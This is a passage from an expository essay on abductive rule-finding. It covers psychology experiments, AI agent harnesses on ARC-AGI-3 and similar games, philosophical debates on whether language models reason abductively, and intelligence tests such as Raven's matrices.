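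A 1980 experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, which made a small change to the task, supports this reading. They told participants that every set of three numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED". Sets that fit Wason's rule were DAXes, and all others were MEDs. Participants used even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the problem much more often. They treated MED as a second rule to discover, so they tried sets they expected to be MEDs. Some of these turned out to be DAXes.

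### Searching for experiments as well as rules

In Wason's task a person has to find both a rule and a set of numbers worth trying. In 1988 the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar described scientific reasoning in general as two linked searches, one through hypotheses and one through possible experiments. They gave 20 students a toy vehicle called BigTrak, which runs short programs typed on a keypad. The students already knew the other keys and had to find out what the "repeat" key did when a number followed it.

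The number in the "repeat" command selects which steps to repeat, so "repeat 2" runs the last two steps once more. Many people first guessed that it set how many times to repeat something. Two programs show how much the choice of experiment matters.

| Hypothesis about "repeat *N*" | Added by "forward, repeat 1" | Added by "forward, left, fire, repeat 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole program *N* more times | forward | forward, left, fire, forward, left, fire |
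| Run the last step *N* more times | forward | fire, fire |
| Run the last *N* steps once more | forward | left, fire |

Klahr and Dunbar called seven of the students theorists. These students rejected their first idea and thought of the correct one before any experiment had clearly pointed to it. The other 13, the experimenters, gave up their first idea and ran programs without a definite hypothesis until a result suggested the rule. They needed about twice as many experiments as the theorists, but their success shows that a person who has run out of ideas can still experiment, and that the results may suggest a new hypothesis.

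Neil Bramley and colleagues found something similar with a version of Zendo, a game in which players arrange small plastic pieces and learn whether each arrangement obeys a hidden rule, such as "at least one piece is red". In a 2018 paper they compared two models of how players come up with rules. One drew rules from a grammar and checked them against the arrangements. The other started from an arrangement that obeyed the hidden rule, described something true of it, and generalized that description into a rule. The second model matched people's guesses better. In 2023 Bramley and Fei Xu compared 54 children, aged about nine, with 50 adults. The children built more elaborate arrangements and proposed more complex and varied rules, but found the simple correct rules less reliably.

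Researchers have since given similar tasks to language models. In 2024 Eryk Banatt and colleagues turned Wason's task into a test called WILT, in which a model proposes sets of three numbers to find a hidden rule such as *x* < *y* < *z*. The best model at the time found only 28% of the rules. Some models chose better tests and others were better at inferring the rule from the results, a difference that resembles the one between Klahr and Dunbar's two searches. Also in 2024, Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues combined a language model, which proposed rules in English for a Zendo-like task, with separate software that tracked the rules' probabilities and selected the most informative experiment. The system matched people's answers better when the researchers assumed that people also consider rules with exceptions.

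Current models do far better on such tasks. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. In one game, P-3, the model first chooses strings and learns whether they obey a rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. With a basic setup, Astra won 11 games at medium reasoning effort and 19 at maximum effort. With software that helped it record and check its hypotheses, it won 19 at medium effort and all 21 at maximum. A possible reason for the improvement appears in the records of one level of P-3, where the better-equipped model varied the order and number of letters until it found a rule that the basic version missed, before risking any lives on an answer.

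### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 makes the two searches harder by hiding the goal as well as the rules. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player can use some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and the selection of a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The game waits for each action, then shows the new grid, sometimes with a short animation of the change.

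Every game has at least six levels. The first shows the player the basic way of interacting and is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it. Later levels combine earlier mechanisms with new ones, and the designers ran random players for a million steps to check that these levels need more than luck. The games rely on core knowledge, including simple physics such as gravity, and exclude letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". The designers also tested the games for novelty with a measure similar to description length. Two games are probably too similar if one program that solves both is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

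A player's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game. Internal calculations don't count as actions, so a system may consider a thousand plans before it presses a key. This makes Peirce's economy of research part of the scoring, because an experiment that reveals nothing uses up as many actions as one that settles the question.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI systems received the same information, and at least two people beat each game, so people can infer a goal from the grids alone. In one public game, LS20, the player carries a symbol around a maze and must make it match a target before reaching the exit. Some places rotate the symbol and others change its colour. The player has to discover all of this by moving around, while using up a limited supply of energy.

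### Writing the rules of a game as a program

A harness is the software around an AI model that stores its notes, passes it observations and carries out its actions. Zeng and colleagues built the harness Schema on the idea that the model should write down what it believes about a game as a program. The program has two parts. One turns the grid into a structured state, with objects, their properties and their relations. The other says how each action changes that state. If *o* is the current grid, *z* is whatever the program remembers from earlier and *a* is an action, the program *P* computes

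(predicted next grid, new memory) = *P*(*z*, *o*, *a*).

The model works through four operations, in whatever order it chooses:

1. It writes or revises the program.
2. The harness replays every action taken so far through the program and lists each prediction that differs from what happened.
3. The harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that would reach a target the model has set.
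4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time, compares each result with the prediction, and stops at the first mismatch.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the last step with LS20. The program predicts that the symbol will stay orange, but it turns blue. The harness cancels the rest of the plan and reports the mismatch to the model. This is evidence that something in the maze changes the symbol's colour.

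Step 2 checks a guess against old evidence and step 4 checks it against new evidence, but neither proves the program right. In the red-square puzzle, "move three cells right" would pass step 2 after two pairs. The target in step 3 doesn't have to be the goal of the game, which can help because the model may request a route to a situation that would settle an open question, such as a row with a wider gap. The model has to identify the open question without help from the harness.

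Zeng and colleagues removed the operations one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions. The scores compare how many actions the model took with how many first-time players took.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
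| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checks while a plan runs | 52.4% |

One model and ten games are too few to rank the three middle rows reliably, but individual games show what went wrong. In a game about mirrors, the version without replay changed its program to fit the current level. This improved its predictions on that level but cut the program's agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%. In LS20, the version without checks assumed that refuelling stations work more than once. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

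Finding a rule does not guarantee using it efficiently. When the version without planning tools reached a later level of LS20, its program had matched all 252 recorded transitions. The model still took 233 actions to finish the level because it had to work out its route by hand. The complete version took 65 actions.

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a similar use of a program in a painting game. Before the model made its first move on a new level, its program had reproduced 38 transitions from earlier levels and drawn the new opening grid exactly. It then simulated 13 actions that would complete the picture. Rules in this form can also remain useful long after they are learned. In MazeBench, a large maze world, GPT-6 Astra with Schema learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to cross a different ice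 maze in 38 actions, and every prediction was correct.

A program has to predict something definite, though, which is awkward early on, when the model may only suspect that colour matters to some object. The harness by Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, keeps hypotheses of this kind in prose beside the program. It also counts what has happened each time an action met a certain type of object. If there have been *n* trials, *m* different effects are possible and effect *e* has occurred *C*(*e*) times, the estimated probability of *e* is

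(1 + *C*(*e*)) / (*m* + *n*).

Suppose a model has pressed "right" six times, and red moved three times and stayed put three times. The estimate is (1 + 3)/(2 + 6), or 50% for each effect. The games in ARC-AGI-3 involve no chance, so a mixed record means the model has failed to distinguish two kinds of situation. If it separates the trials by whether a bar was next to red, it may find that red stayed put in all three trials with a bar there and moved in all three without one. The estimate for the observed effect in each situation rises to (1 + 3)/(2 + 3), or 80%, and more trials with the same results would bring it closer to 100%. The harness directs exploration towards actions with mixed records or few trials.

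OPINE-World also treats plans as experiments. It pursues whatever its program implies will win the level, and if the plan fails, the failure is evidence about something that matters to the goal. Courtis and colleagues point out that a plan can't include a mechanism the program has no way to describe, so the system also needs exploration for its own sake. When they removed the record of uncertain effects, the score fell by about 20 points, from 78.4%.

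### Notes and pictures instead of programs

Other systems have mastered the same games without writing any program. The harness in *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows the model pictures of the grid and saves every frame. The model keeps two files of notes in ordinary language, predicts the effect of its next action, and can retrieve and enlarge any part of an earlier frame. It completed all 25 public games. When Han and colleagues built up the harness in stages with GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 70% with notes but no saved frames, and 94% after they added the frames.

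With Schema, Zeng and colleagues found that prose notes worked worse than a program, but switching to prose also meant that the harness could no longer replay the rule against the evidence. VISTA's model can't replay its rules automatically either, but it can look back at the original observations. Being able to do so may matter more than the language the rule is written in, though the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

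With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra described unfamiliar games in a compact symbolic form, between prose and code. It wrote the mechanisms as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of a game and plan its actions. For the red-square puzzle, a note in this style might be "R→ until R+1 = B". Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

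Such notes probably omit much of what the model has inferred. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and up to 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between actions.

### What people say while they play

Records of actions alone don't show why a player acted. Someone who pushes the same block five times may be testing a rule, carrying out a plan or persisting in a mistake. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to talk continuously while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and showed them a reminder after about ten seconds of silence. The data consist of 144 completed games by 64 people. For comparison, the researchers used published records of AI systems, including 119 completed games by VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World. A language model labelled the purposes of actions and the moments when players recognised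 a mechanism. The researchers checked samples of these labels, and in one sample 97 of 100 were correct.

Both people and models sometimes guessed a mechanism before they had seen it work. For example, one participant picked out a green spot as the goal before reaching it. People made such early guesses for 4.0% of the mechanisms they recognised, and models for 7.3% to 11.3%, depending on which of the three harnesses they used. Both groups also used analogies. One participant took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games but dropped the idea when it failed, and in a Schema run the model compared a game to the puzzle Lights Out.

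The groups differed more in how they described mechanisms. Liu and colleagues call a description qualitative if it leaves out some of the conditions, timing or amounts. For example, one participant noticed that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lure it on a detour, but didn't mention how far behind it stayed. Such descriptions appeared in 50.0% of human games and 14.3% of AI games. The AI records more often contained exact figures, such as a downward movement of six pixels. A rough rule was evidently enough for the participant who planned the detour, and it would have been quicker to find than an exact one.

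Liu and colleagues also sorted the actions that players took to gain information.

| Purpose | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring something unfamiliar without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected result | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| More than one of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

People explored without a hypothesis, as Klahr and Dunbar's experimenters did, more often than the AI systems. One person said they didn't know what some new purple objects were, clicked on them, and then tried making another object jump over them. The size of the difference is uncertain because of the mixed cases in the last row. If every mixed case among the AI systems included some exploration of this kind, the AI systems' share would be 46.2%, higher than the human share.

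The number of mistakes researchers can find depends heavily on the type of record. Liu and colleagues found 15 wrong conclusions about mechanisms in the 144 human games and 593 in the 119 AI games. People corrected 11 of theirs, and the AI systems corrected 451. People probably formed more than one wrong belief in every ten games but left many unspoken, while beliefs in code and written notes are explicit enough to check. Liu and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

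The same problem affects the figures for qualitative descriptions. A person who says "it follows me" may have noticed the exact delay without mentioning it. A model using Schema has to write exact amounts because its program must predict the next grid, so its precision may come from the harness rather than from how the model would otherwise think. Talking may also have changed how people played, especially since the instructions prioritized detailed explanation over speed. The human data exclude everyone who gave up, so we can't tell from them whether exploring without a hypothesis helps people succeed.

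A written record also leaves out some of what an AI system has inferred. Liu and colleagues searched Astra's public records for evidence that it had recognised each mechanism it could have observed. With the standard harness, Astra completed only 12 of the 25 games, but they found such evidence for 77.5% of the mechanisms. With the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning, Astra completed all 25 games, but they found evidence for only 41.2% of the mechanisms.

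## Whether language models reason abductively

A language model that writes "red moves right until it touches the bar" has produced a hypothesis that would explain the examples if it were true. This looks like abduction on Peirce's later definition. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that it isn't, or that no computer could perform abduction, though they disagree about what is missing.

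### Fodor: everything one believes

Jerry Fodor, who proposed the language of thought, argued in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that computation can't explain abduction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computation responds only to the form of the symbols it works on, meaning their parts and how those parts are arranged.
2. How good a hypothesis is depends on how it fits with everything else a person believes, for example on whether it makes the whole simpler.
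3. This fit is not part of the hypothesis's own form.
4. A computation must therefore either ignore the fit or go through all the person's beliefs every time, which would take far too long.

In one of his examples, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates the plans of someone who meant to sail to Chicago, but not those of someone who meant to fly there. The thought is the same in both cases, so its form can't show how much it complicates a plan.

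Fodor assumed that people take such things into account, and concluded that much of the human mind is not this kind of computer. One reply is that people also rely on rules of thumb. Steven Pinker objected in 2005 that Fodor had modelled everyday thinking on science, where whole communities work on a question for years. The student in Wason's experiment who announced the same rejected rule twice in different words was not consulting everything they believed. Fodor had anticipated the reply about rules of thumb, and answered that choosing the right one again depends on everything a person believes. But people often choose badly, and his answer raises a problem only if they usually choose well.

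Language models also cast doubt on step 4. Most of them are transformers, networks that compute a representation of each word from the words before it, using parameters that store what the network learned in training. A sentence about the wind therefore gets a different representation after a sentence about sailing than after one about flying, without the network having to go through a list of beliefs. This doesn't show that a model weighs a hypothesis against everything it has learned, but nobody has shown that people do that either.

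### Larson: no known method

The computer scientist Erik Larson argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that general intelligence needs abduction, which can't be built out of deduction and induction. In his view, every known AI technique is one or the other, since hand-written logic performs deduction and machine learning performs induction. He concluded that nobody knows how to build a machine that reasons abductively.

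The claim about machine learning is the weak point. Training a network is inductive in the sense that it generalises from cases, but this describes how the network was made, not everything it can do afterwards. People also learn to speak by generalising from what they hear, and then use language to propose hypotheses. If a trained network writes a program that explains a new puzzle, calling its training inductive doesn't settle whether it performed abduction.

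Larson was also writing when the best ARC program had solved only about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. By December 2026 the winning system had solved 91.25% of a harder set. His claim that there is no known method for abduction can now be true only if such systems find their rules some other way.

### Floridi: the form without the reasoning

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend a position of this kind. They wrote in December 2025, when GPT-5.1 was current. Their argument has four steps:

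1. A language model learns how likely each next word is, and writes by drawing on those probabilities.
2. Much of its training text consists of people's explanations, so the likely continuation of a question often has the form of an explanation.
3. Reasoning to an explanation requires some grasp of what the words refer to, and a way to check whether the explanation is true. A model by itself has neither.
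4. The model therefore reproduces the form of abduction without performing it.

When someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a language model may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and add that the battery is more likely. Its training data contains many such answers, including ones that end by naming the most likely cause. In an unusual case, the model may give a familiar explanation that is wrong, or invent one, where a person would admit to not knowing. Floridi and colleagues call this "over-abduction".

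Whether abduction requires checking a hypothesis depends on how abduction is defined. For Peirce, abduction ends with a reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true, and checking it belongs to induction. Floridi and colleagues write that models seem to perform only the stage that generates candidate hypotheses, and they recommend using models to brainstorm. Someone who follows Peirce can accept nearly everything they say about verification and still conclude that models perform abduction.

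A developer can also combine a model with a checker, as in a refinement loop. Floridi and colleagues reply that this only confirms their view, just as a model that needs a calculator for hard sums is not itself a calculator. They seem right about the model alone. But people also rely on instruments and colleagues, and we can just as well ask whether the combined system reasons abductively.

Their remaining objection is about reference. They argue that a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, while a model predicts the word "fire". This objection is stronger for cars than for grid puzzles, where the thing to explain is in the model's input and running the program shows whether the rule is right about it.

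The last reply is a functional definition, under which a system performs abduction if it produces hypotheses that would explain the observations, however it arrives at them. This definition makes the question testable, but it is too broad, because a stored list of published ARC solutions would qualify. The useful evidence is therefore about whether models find rules for puzzles they haven't seen, and whether they use those rules to produce their answers.

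### Right answers by unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". For each of the 480 test grids, each model gave an output grid and stated its rule in words. The researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect because it did not fit them. For comparison, they also classified rules that people had written in an earlier study.

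| | Right answers | With an intended rule | With an unintended rule | With an incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The last three columns are shares of the right answers. The figures for people leave out the 18.8% of their rules that the researchers couldn't classify.

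In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the code number of their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example even though the code numbers are arbitrary labels, but it gave the wrong grid for the test input. In another puzzle, where the answer is the middle colour, Claude looked for the rarest code numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to be right.

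Gemini's rule was unintended, but it was still an abduction because it would explain the examples if it were true. Gemini's mistake was to treat the order of the codes as meaningful. The results show that models often build their rules from different concepts than people do. Part of the difference comes from the format, since people saw coloured pictures and had no code numbers to sort.

When the models received pictures too, they drew far fewer correct grids but often still found the rule. Gemini's accuracy was 5.8%, but it stated the intended rule in 23.5% of cases. For o3, the figures were 29.2% and 40.0%. Accuracy alone therefore underestimates the models' ability to reason abductively in this setting.

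The classification involved judgement, though four people who independently sorted a sample agreed 84.8% of the time on average. But when a model took the same test three times, its rules all fell into the same class in only a little over half of cases.

These models are now old, and later ones solve many more puzzles, but GPT-5.2 still showed some dependence on number codes. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. Accuracy in two runs was 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. The familiar digits evidently helped the model, though it kept most of its accuracy without them.

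### Using the same rule again

A model that has found a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, asking them to use each rule in five ways:

- write it as a program
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
- make a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
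- find an input that would produce a given output.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 drew the correct output for 84% to 89% of the puzzles. The five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles.

Some of this fall comes simply from requiring five passes, since a model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again from the examples and may have found it once and missed it the next time. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. Models also often contradicted a correct program they had written for the same puzzle. These results fit the view that a model's grasp of a rule is less stable than a person's, though the study didn't give people the five tests.

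The models did much worse on 50 new puzzles, passing all five tests on 1% to 8% of them. For each puzzle, at least one member of the research team other than its author had drawn the correct output. The low scores may partly reflect limits on how much the models reasoned, because most of them ran at a low effort setting.

In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues published *ConceptARC at Scale*, a paper with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test inputs that require the same rule. They tested models with downloadable weights, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

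The model probably finds the whole rule for some puzzles, and for others finds only part of it or makes mistakes applying it. If it always either applied the correct rule perfectly or found no part of it, it would get all ten of a puzzle's inputs right or almost none. If each answer independently had a 63.5% chance of being right, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time. The model's results fall between these extremes.

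### Scoring a set of hypotheses

Most of these tests favour the rule the maker intended. GEAR, the scoring method that He and colleagues published in September 2025, doesn't require an intended rule. A model proposes one program after another for the same examples, and software scores the whole set on three measures:

- consistency, the share of programs that reproduce every example
- generalizability, the share of new inputs for which a program gives an answer
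- diversity, how much the consistent programs differ in their answers to those inputs.

Two rules for the red-square puzzle show how diversity works.

| New row | "Move three cells right" | "Move right until touching the bar" |
|---|---|---|
| Red at 3, bar at 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Red at 3, bar at 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Red at 1, bar at 8 | 4 | 7 |

The two rules make five distinct predictions for three rows, or 5/3 ≈ 1.7 per row. They share one of the five, so their dissimilarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Adding the rule "go to the cell just left of the bar" would add no new predictions, because it always agrees with the touching rule on these rows.

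The nine models in the study included OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini and versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A run ended after three bad proposals, meaning programs that didn't work, contradicted an example or mostly repeated earlier predictions. So across all models and problems, 40,500 of the 50,340 proposals were bad, which leaves about 0.7 good new hypotheses per model and problem. For models with around 70 billion parameters, only about a fifth of the proposals fitted the examples. OpenAI's two reasoning models did clearly better. Larger models did not generally produce more varied rules than smaller ones.

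On a functional definition, these models were performing abduction, though not very productively. GEAR doesn't measure whether a hypothesis is sensible. The grue-like rule "move three cells if the bar is in cell 5 or 6, and otherwise stay put" would score well because it fits both pairs, gives an answer for every row, and its predictions differ from those of the two serious candidates. Still, hypotheses with higher scores were more likely to fit hidden examples in most settings, which partly supports the method.

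Later models have made the consistency figures out of date, at least on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-5.4 now gets most outputs right on the first attempt. This accuracy doesn't measure variety, because a model can solve every puzzle by producing the same good rule for it each time.

### Abduction compared with deduction

In their 2026 syllogism study, Abe and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models) on 216 abductive and 216 deductive problems. Without worked examples, GPT-4 solved 41.7% of the abductive problems and 72.2% of the deductive ones. With eight worked examples, Llama 3 70B had the highest abductive score of the four models, 75.5%, and solved 84.7% of the deductive problems.

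In half of the abductive problems, the correct answer was that neither option is a good explanation. Without worked examples, GPT-4 never chose this answer. In all of these problems, one of the options follows from the premises. For example, if everything waterproof is sold at a shop and these shoes are waterproof, it follows that the shop sells the shoes, but this doesn't explain why they are waterproof. The rates that Abe and colleagues report imply that GPT-4 chose the option that follows in 103 of these 108 problems. Its errors therefore seem to come from giving a consequence where the question asked for an explanation, rather than from over-abduction. In the other 108 problems, where a good explanation was available, it chose correctly 90 times.

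Abe and colleagues also limited answers to ten tokens, which left models no room to reason in writing, and they didn't test people. Newer models do much better on at least one related task. In AbductionRules, a model is given a set of rules and has to supply a missing fact that would explain an observation. When Salimi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on this task, its answers scored 99.9% on a measure of word overlap with the expected answers.

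Salimi and colleagues also pooled results from three 2025 studies that tested models on more than one kind of reasoning. Median accuracy was 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. These figures are not a very reliable ranking of the three abilities, because each kind of reasoning was tested on its own datasets, and some datasets are harder than others. Some of the work labelled "induction" may also be abduction in Peirce's later sense.

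Salimi and colleagues' tests offer a better comparison because they keep the subject matter the same. The best model put the correct diagnosis among its top three in 98.7% of cases when it ranked diseases from a list. When models had to come up with diseases themselves, the best score was 63.0%. Choosing a known explanation is evidently easier than recalling one, though neither task requires the model to invent a new disease. On everyday stories, by contrast, GPT-5.4's explanations often beat those written by people, winning 71.3% of comparisons on ART and 84.0% on a set of stories with unlikely outcomes.

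### Inside the network

Answers alone can't show whether a network uses a rule or copies familiar wording. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the rule in the network itself. They studied Llama 3 70B and other open models on very simple patterns, such as this one:

lamp, river, lamp

cup, stone, cup

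sun, door, ?

The answer is "sun", because the third word repeats the first. Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words. Heads in the early layers replace each word with something like a variable, so that "lamp, river, lamp" becomes A, B, A. Heads in the middle layers use this pattern to predict that A comes next. Heads in the later layers look up which word A stands for in the current line and return "sun".

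To test this account, the researchers copied activity from a run in which the third word repeats the first into a run in which it repeats the second. Copying the activity of the relevant heads changed which rule the network followed, which is evidence that these heads help produce the answer.

The words in these patterns were arbitrary, so the network can't have relied on "sun" often following "door". It had to represent a relation that holds whatever the words are. This counts against the idea that models only repeat common word sequences, but it doesn't contradict all of Floridi and colleagues' argument, since a mechanism for handling variables can come from predicting text. The experiment also provides little evidence about invention, because the network had to recognise one of a few simple patterns, which is closer to selective than to creative abduction, and it gave the next word without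 stating a rule.

Mondorf and colleagues found a related structure in a model working on grids. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read the examples, and measured how often the activity for two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring, was closer together than the activity for two with different operations. Chance would give 50%, but the figure rose to 73.4% in a middle layer and was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The network therefore carries information about the type of change before it starts to answer. This evidence is correlational, because they did not alter the activity to see whether the answer changed.

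Neither study shows how a model generates a hypothesis that it then writes down and revises. Salimi and colleagues list this as an open question, along with which parts of a network compare rival explanations.

### Proofs of old conjectures

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence against the view that models only reproduce familiar explanations. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Lean verification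 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof is correct.

Each step of a proof is a deduction, but finding the proof takes more than drawing consequences. Peirce distinguished proofs that only unpack their premises from proofs he called theorematic, in which the reasoner has to introduce something new, such as an extra line in a geometrical figure. A long proof needs many such additions. The reasoner has to guess that an intermediate claim is true and would help, then try to prove it. Such a guess resembles a hypothesis adopted for testing.

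No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude can't have copied one. Floridi and colleagues allow that models recombine known pieces in new ways, and Claude may have done this. But mathematicians also work largely by recombining known ideas, so this description doesn't distinguish models from mathematicians.

The proofs reveal less about who had which idea. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but later "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he says in a quote in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).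 OpenAI denies having seen that work.

All of these problems had a precise statement and a way to recognise success, so a system could discard many bad guesses and stop when one succeeded. Bernhard Riemann had neither in 1859. He had to see that the zeros of the zeta function mattered to the primes, and then guess where all the zeros lie. Peirce's form of abduction begins with a surprising fact. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had chosen what needed explaining 167 years before Claude worked on it.

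## What rule-finding tests measure

In an intelligence test, too, someone else has chosen what needs explaining, and the person taking it only has to find the rule. Psychologists use hidden rules to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished it from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has learned. Someone who reads a lot has an advantage in a vocabulary test, but should have much less of one when looking for a rule about circles and squares.

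### Raven's matrices

The British psychologist John Raven published the best-known test of this kind in 1938. Each item is a pattern with a piece missing, usually a grid of figures, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from six or eight options. An easy item, described in words, might look like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 circle | 2 squares | 3 triangles |
| 1 square | 2 triangles | 3 circles |
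| 1 triangle | 2 circles | ? |

The answer is three squares. The number of shapes rises by one along each row, and each row uses circles, squares and triangles once each.

In *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell found that five types of rule covered nearly all the items in the advanced version of the test. The example contains two of them. Of the other three, one keeps a feature the same along the row, one adds or subtracts figures to make the third, and one puts a feature in only two of the three cells. The researchers also tracked students' eye movements and asked them to think aloud. The students compared neighbouring figures in pairs and found the rules one at a time.

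The researchers then wrote two programs that worked in a similar way. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of 34 items, about as many as the median student, and BETTERAVEN solved 32, about as many as the best students. BETTERAVEN could find more abstract rules, including those in which a feature is missing from one cell. It also kept better track of its goals, such as which rules it had found and which features it still had to explain. In a separate experiment, students who made more errors on Raven's test also tended to make more on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs (a correlation of 0.77). The Tower of Hanoi has no hidden rule, but people must keep track of many subgoals to solve it. Part of what Raven's test measures therefore seems to be the ability to keep track of goals rather than the ability to think of a rule.

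Carpenter and colleagues gave both programs the types of rule in advance, along with symbolic descriptions of the figures. The programs only had to select and combine known rules, so their success provides little evidence about how a person comes up with a type of rule for the first time.

### What makes an answer correct

A multiple-choice test can leave a rival answer off the list of options, but ARC solvers draw their own answers. With only two example pairs, the red-square puzzle has two plausible answers, cell 4 and cell 7. The simplest way to mark it is to accept only the answer its maker intended. Psychologists usually also check whether people who do well on the rest of the test tend to choose the official answer, and keep the item if they do. Passing this check shows that high scorers tend to think like the maker, but it doesn't show that people who answered differently made a mistake.

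The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo tried to do without the maker's opinion. His C-test, described in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2000), consists of letter series such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. He measured an item's difficulty by the complexity of its simplest explanation, using a formula by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time:

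complexity = length in bits + log₂(number of steps).

The C-test excludes any series that a rival explanation of similar complexity would continue differently. It also excludes explanations that treat part of a series as an exception. People's results on the test correlated with their scores on a conventional intelligence test.

The red-square puzzle would probably fail this filter. Ignoring running time, its two main rules took 8 and 10 bits in the earlier example, and the longer rule became the shorter one when "touching" was made a primitive. Adding the pair in which red moves from cell 3 to cell 9 with the bar at cell 10 would fix the puzzle. "Move right until touching the bar" and "go to the cell just left of the bar" would both still fit, but both give cell 7 as the answer. A good item needs a single reasonable answer, even if several rules lead to it. Longer, grue-like rules would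 still give other answers, and whether the filter excludes them depends on the language someone chose for writing the rules.

ARC's makers rely on people instead. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and that every puzzle in the final set had at least two solvers. This shows that people can find the intended rule, but a puzzle that two people out of ten solved would qualify even if the other eight all gave the same alternative answer. ARC allows two attempts, which reduces the problem because a solver could submit both cell 4 and cell 7, but that solver would get full credit without deciding between the rules.

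### Chollet's definition of intelligence

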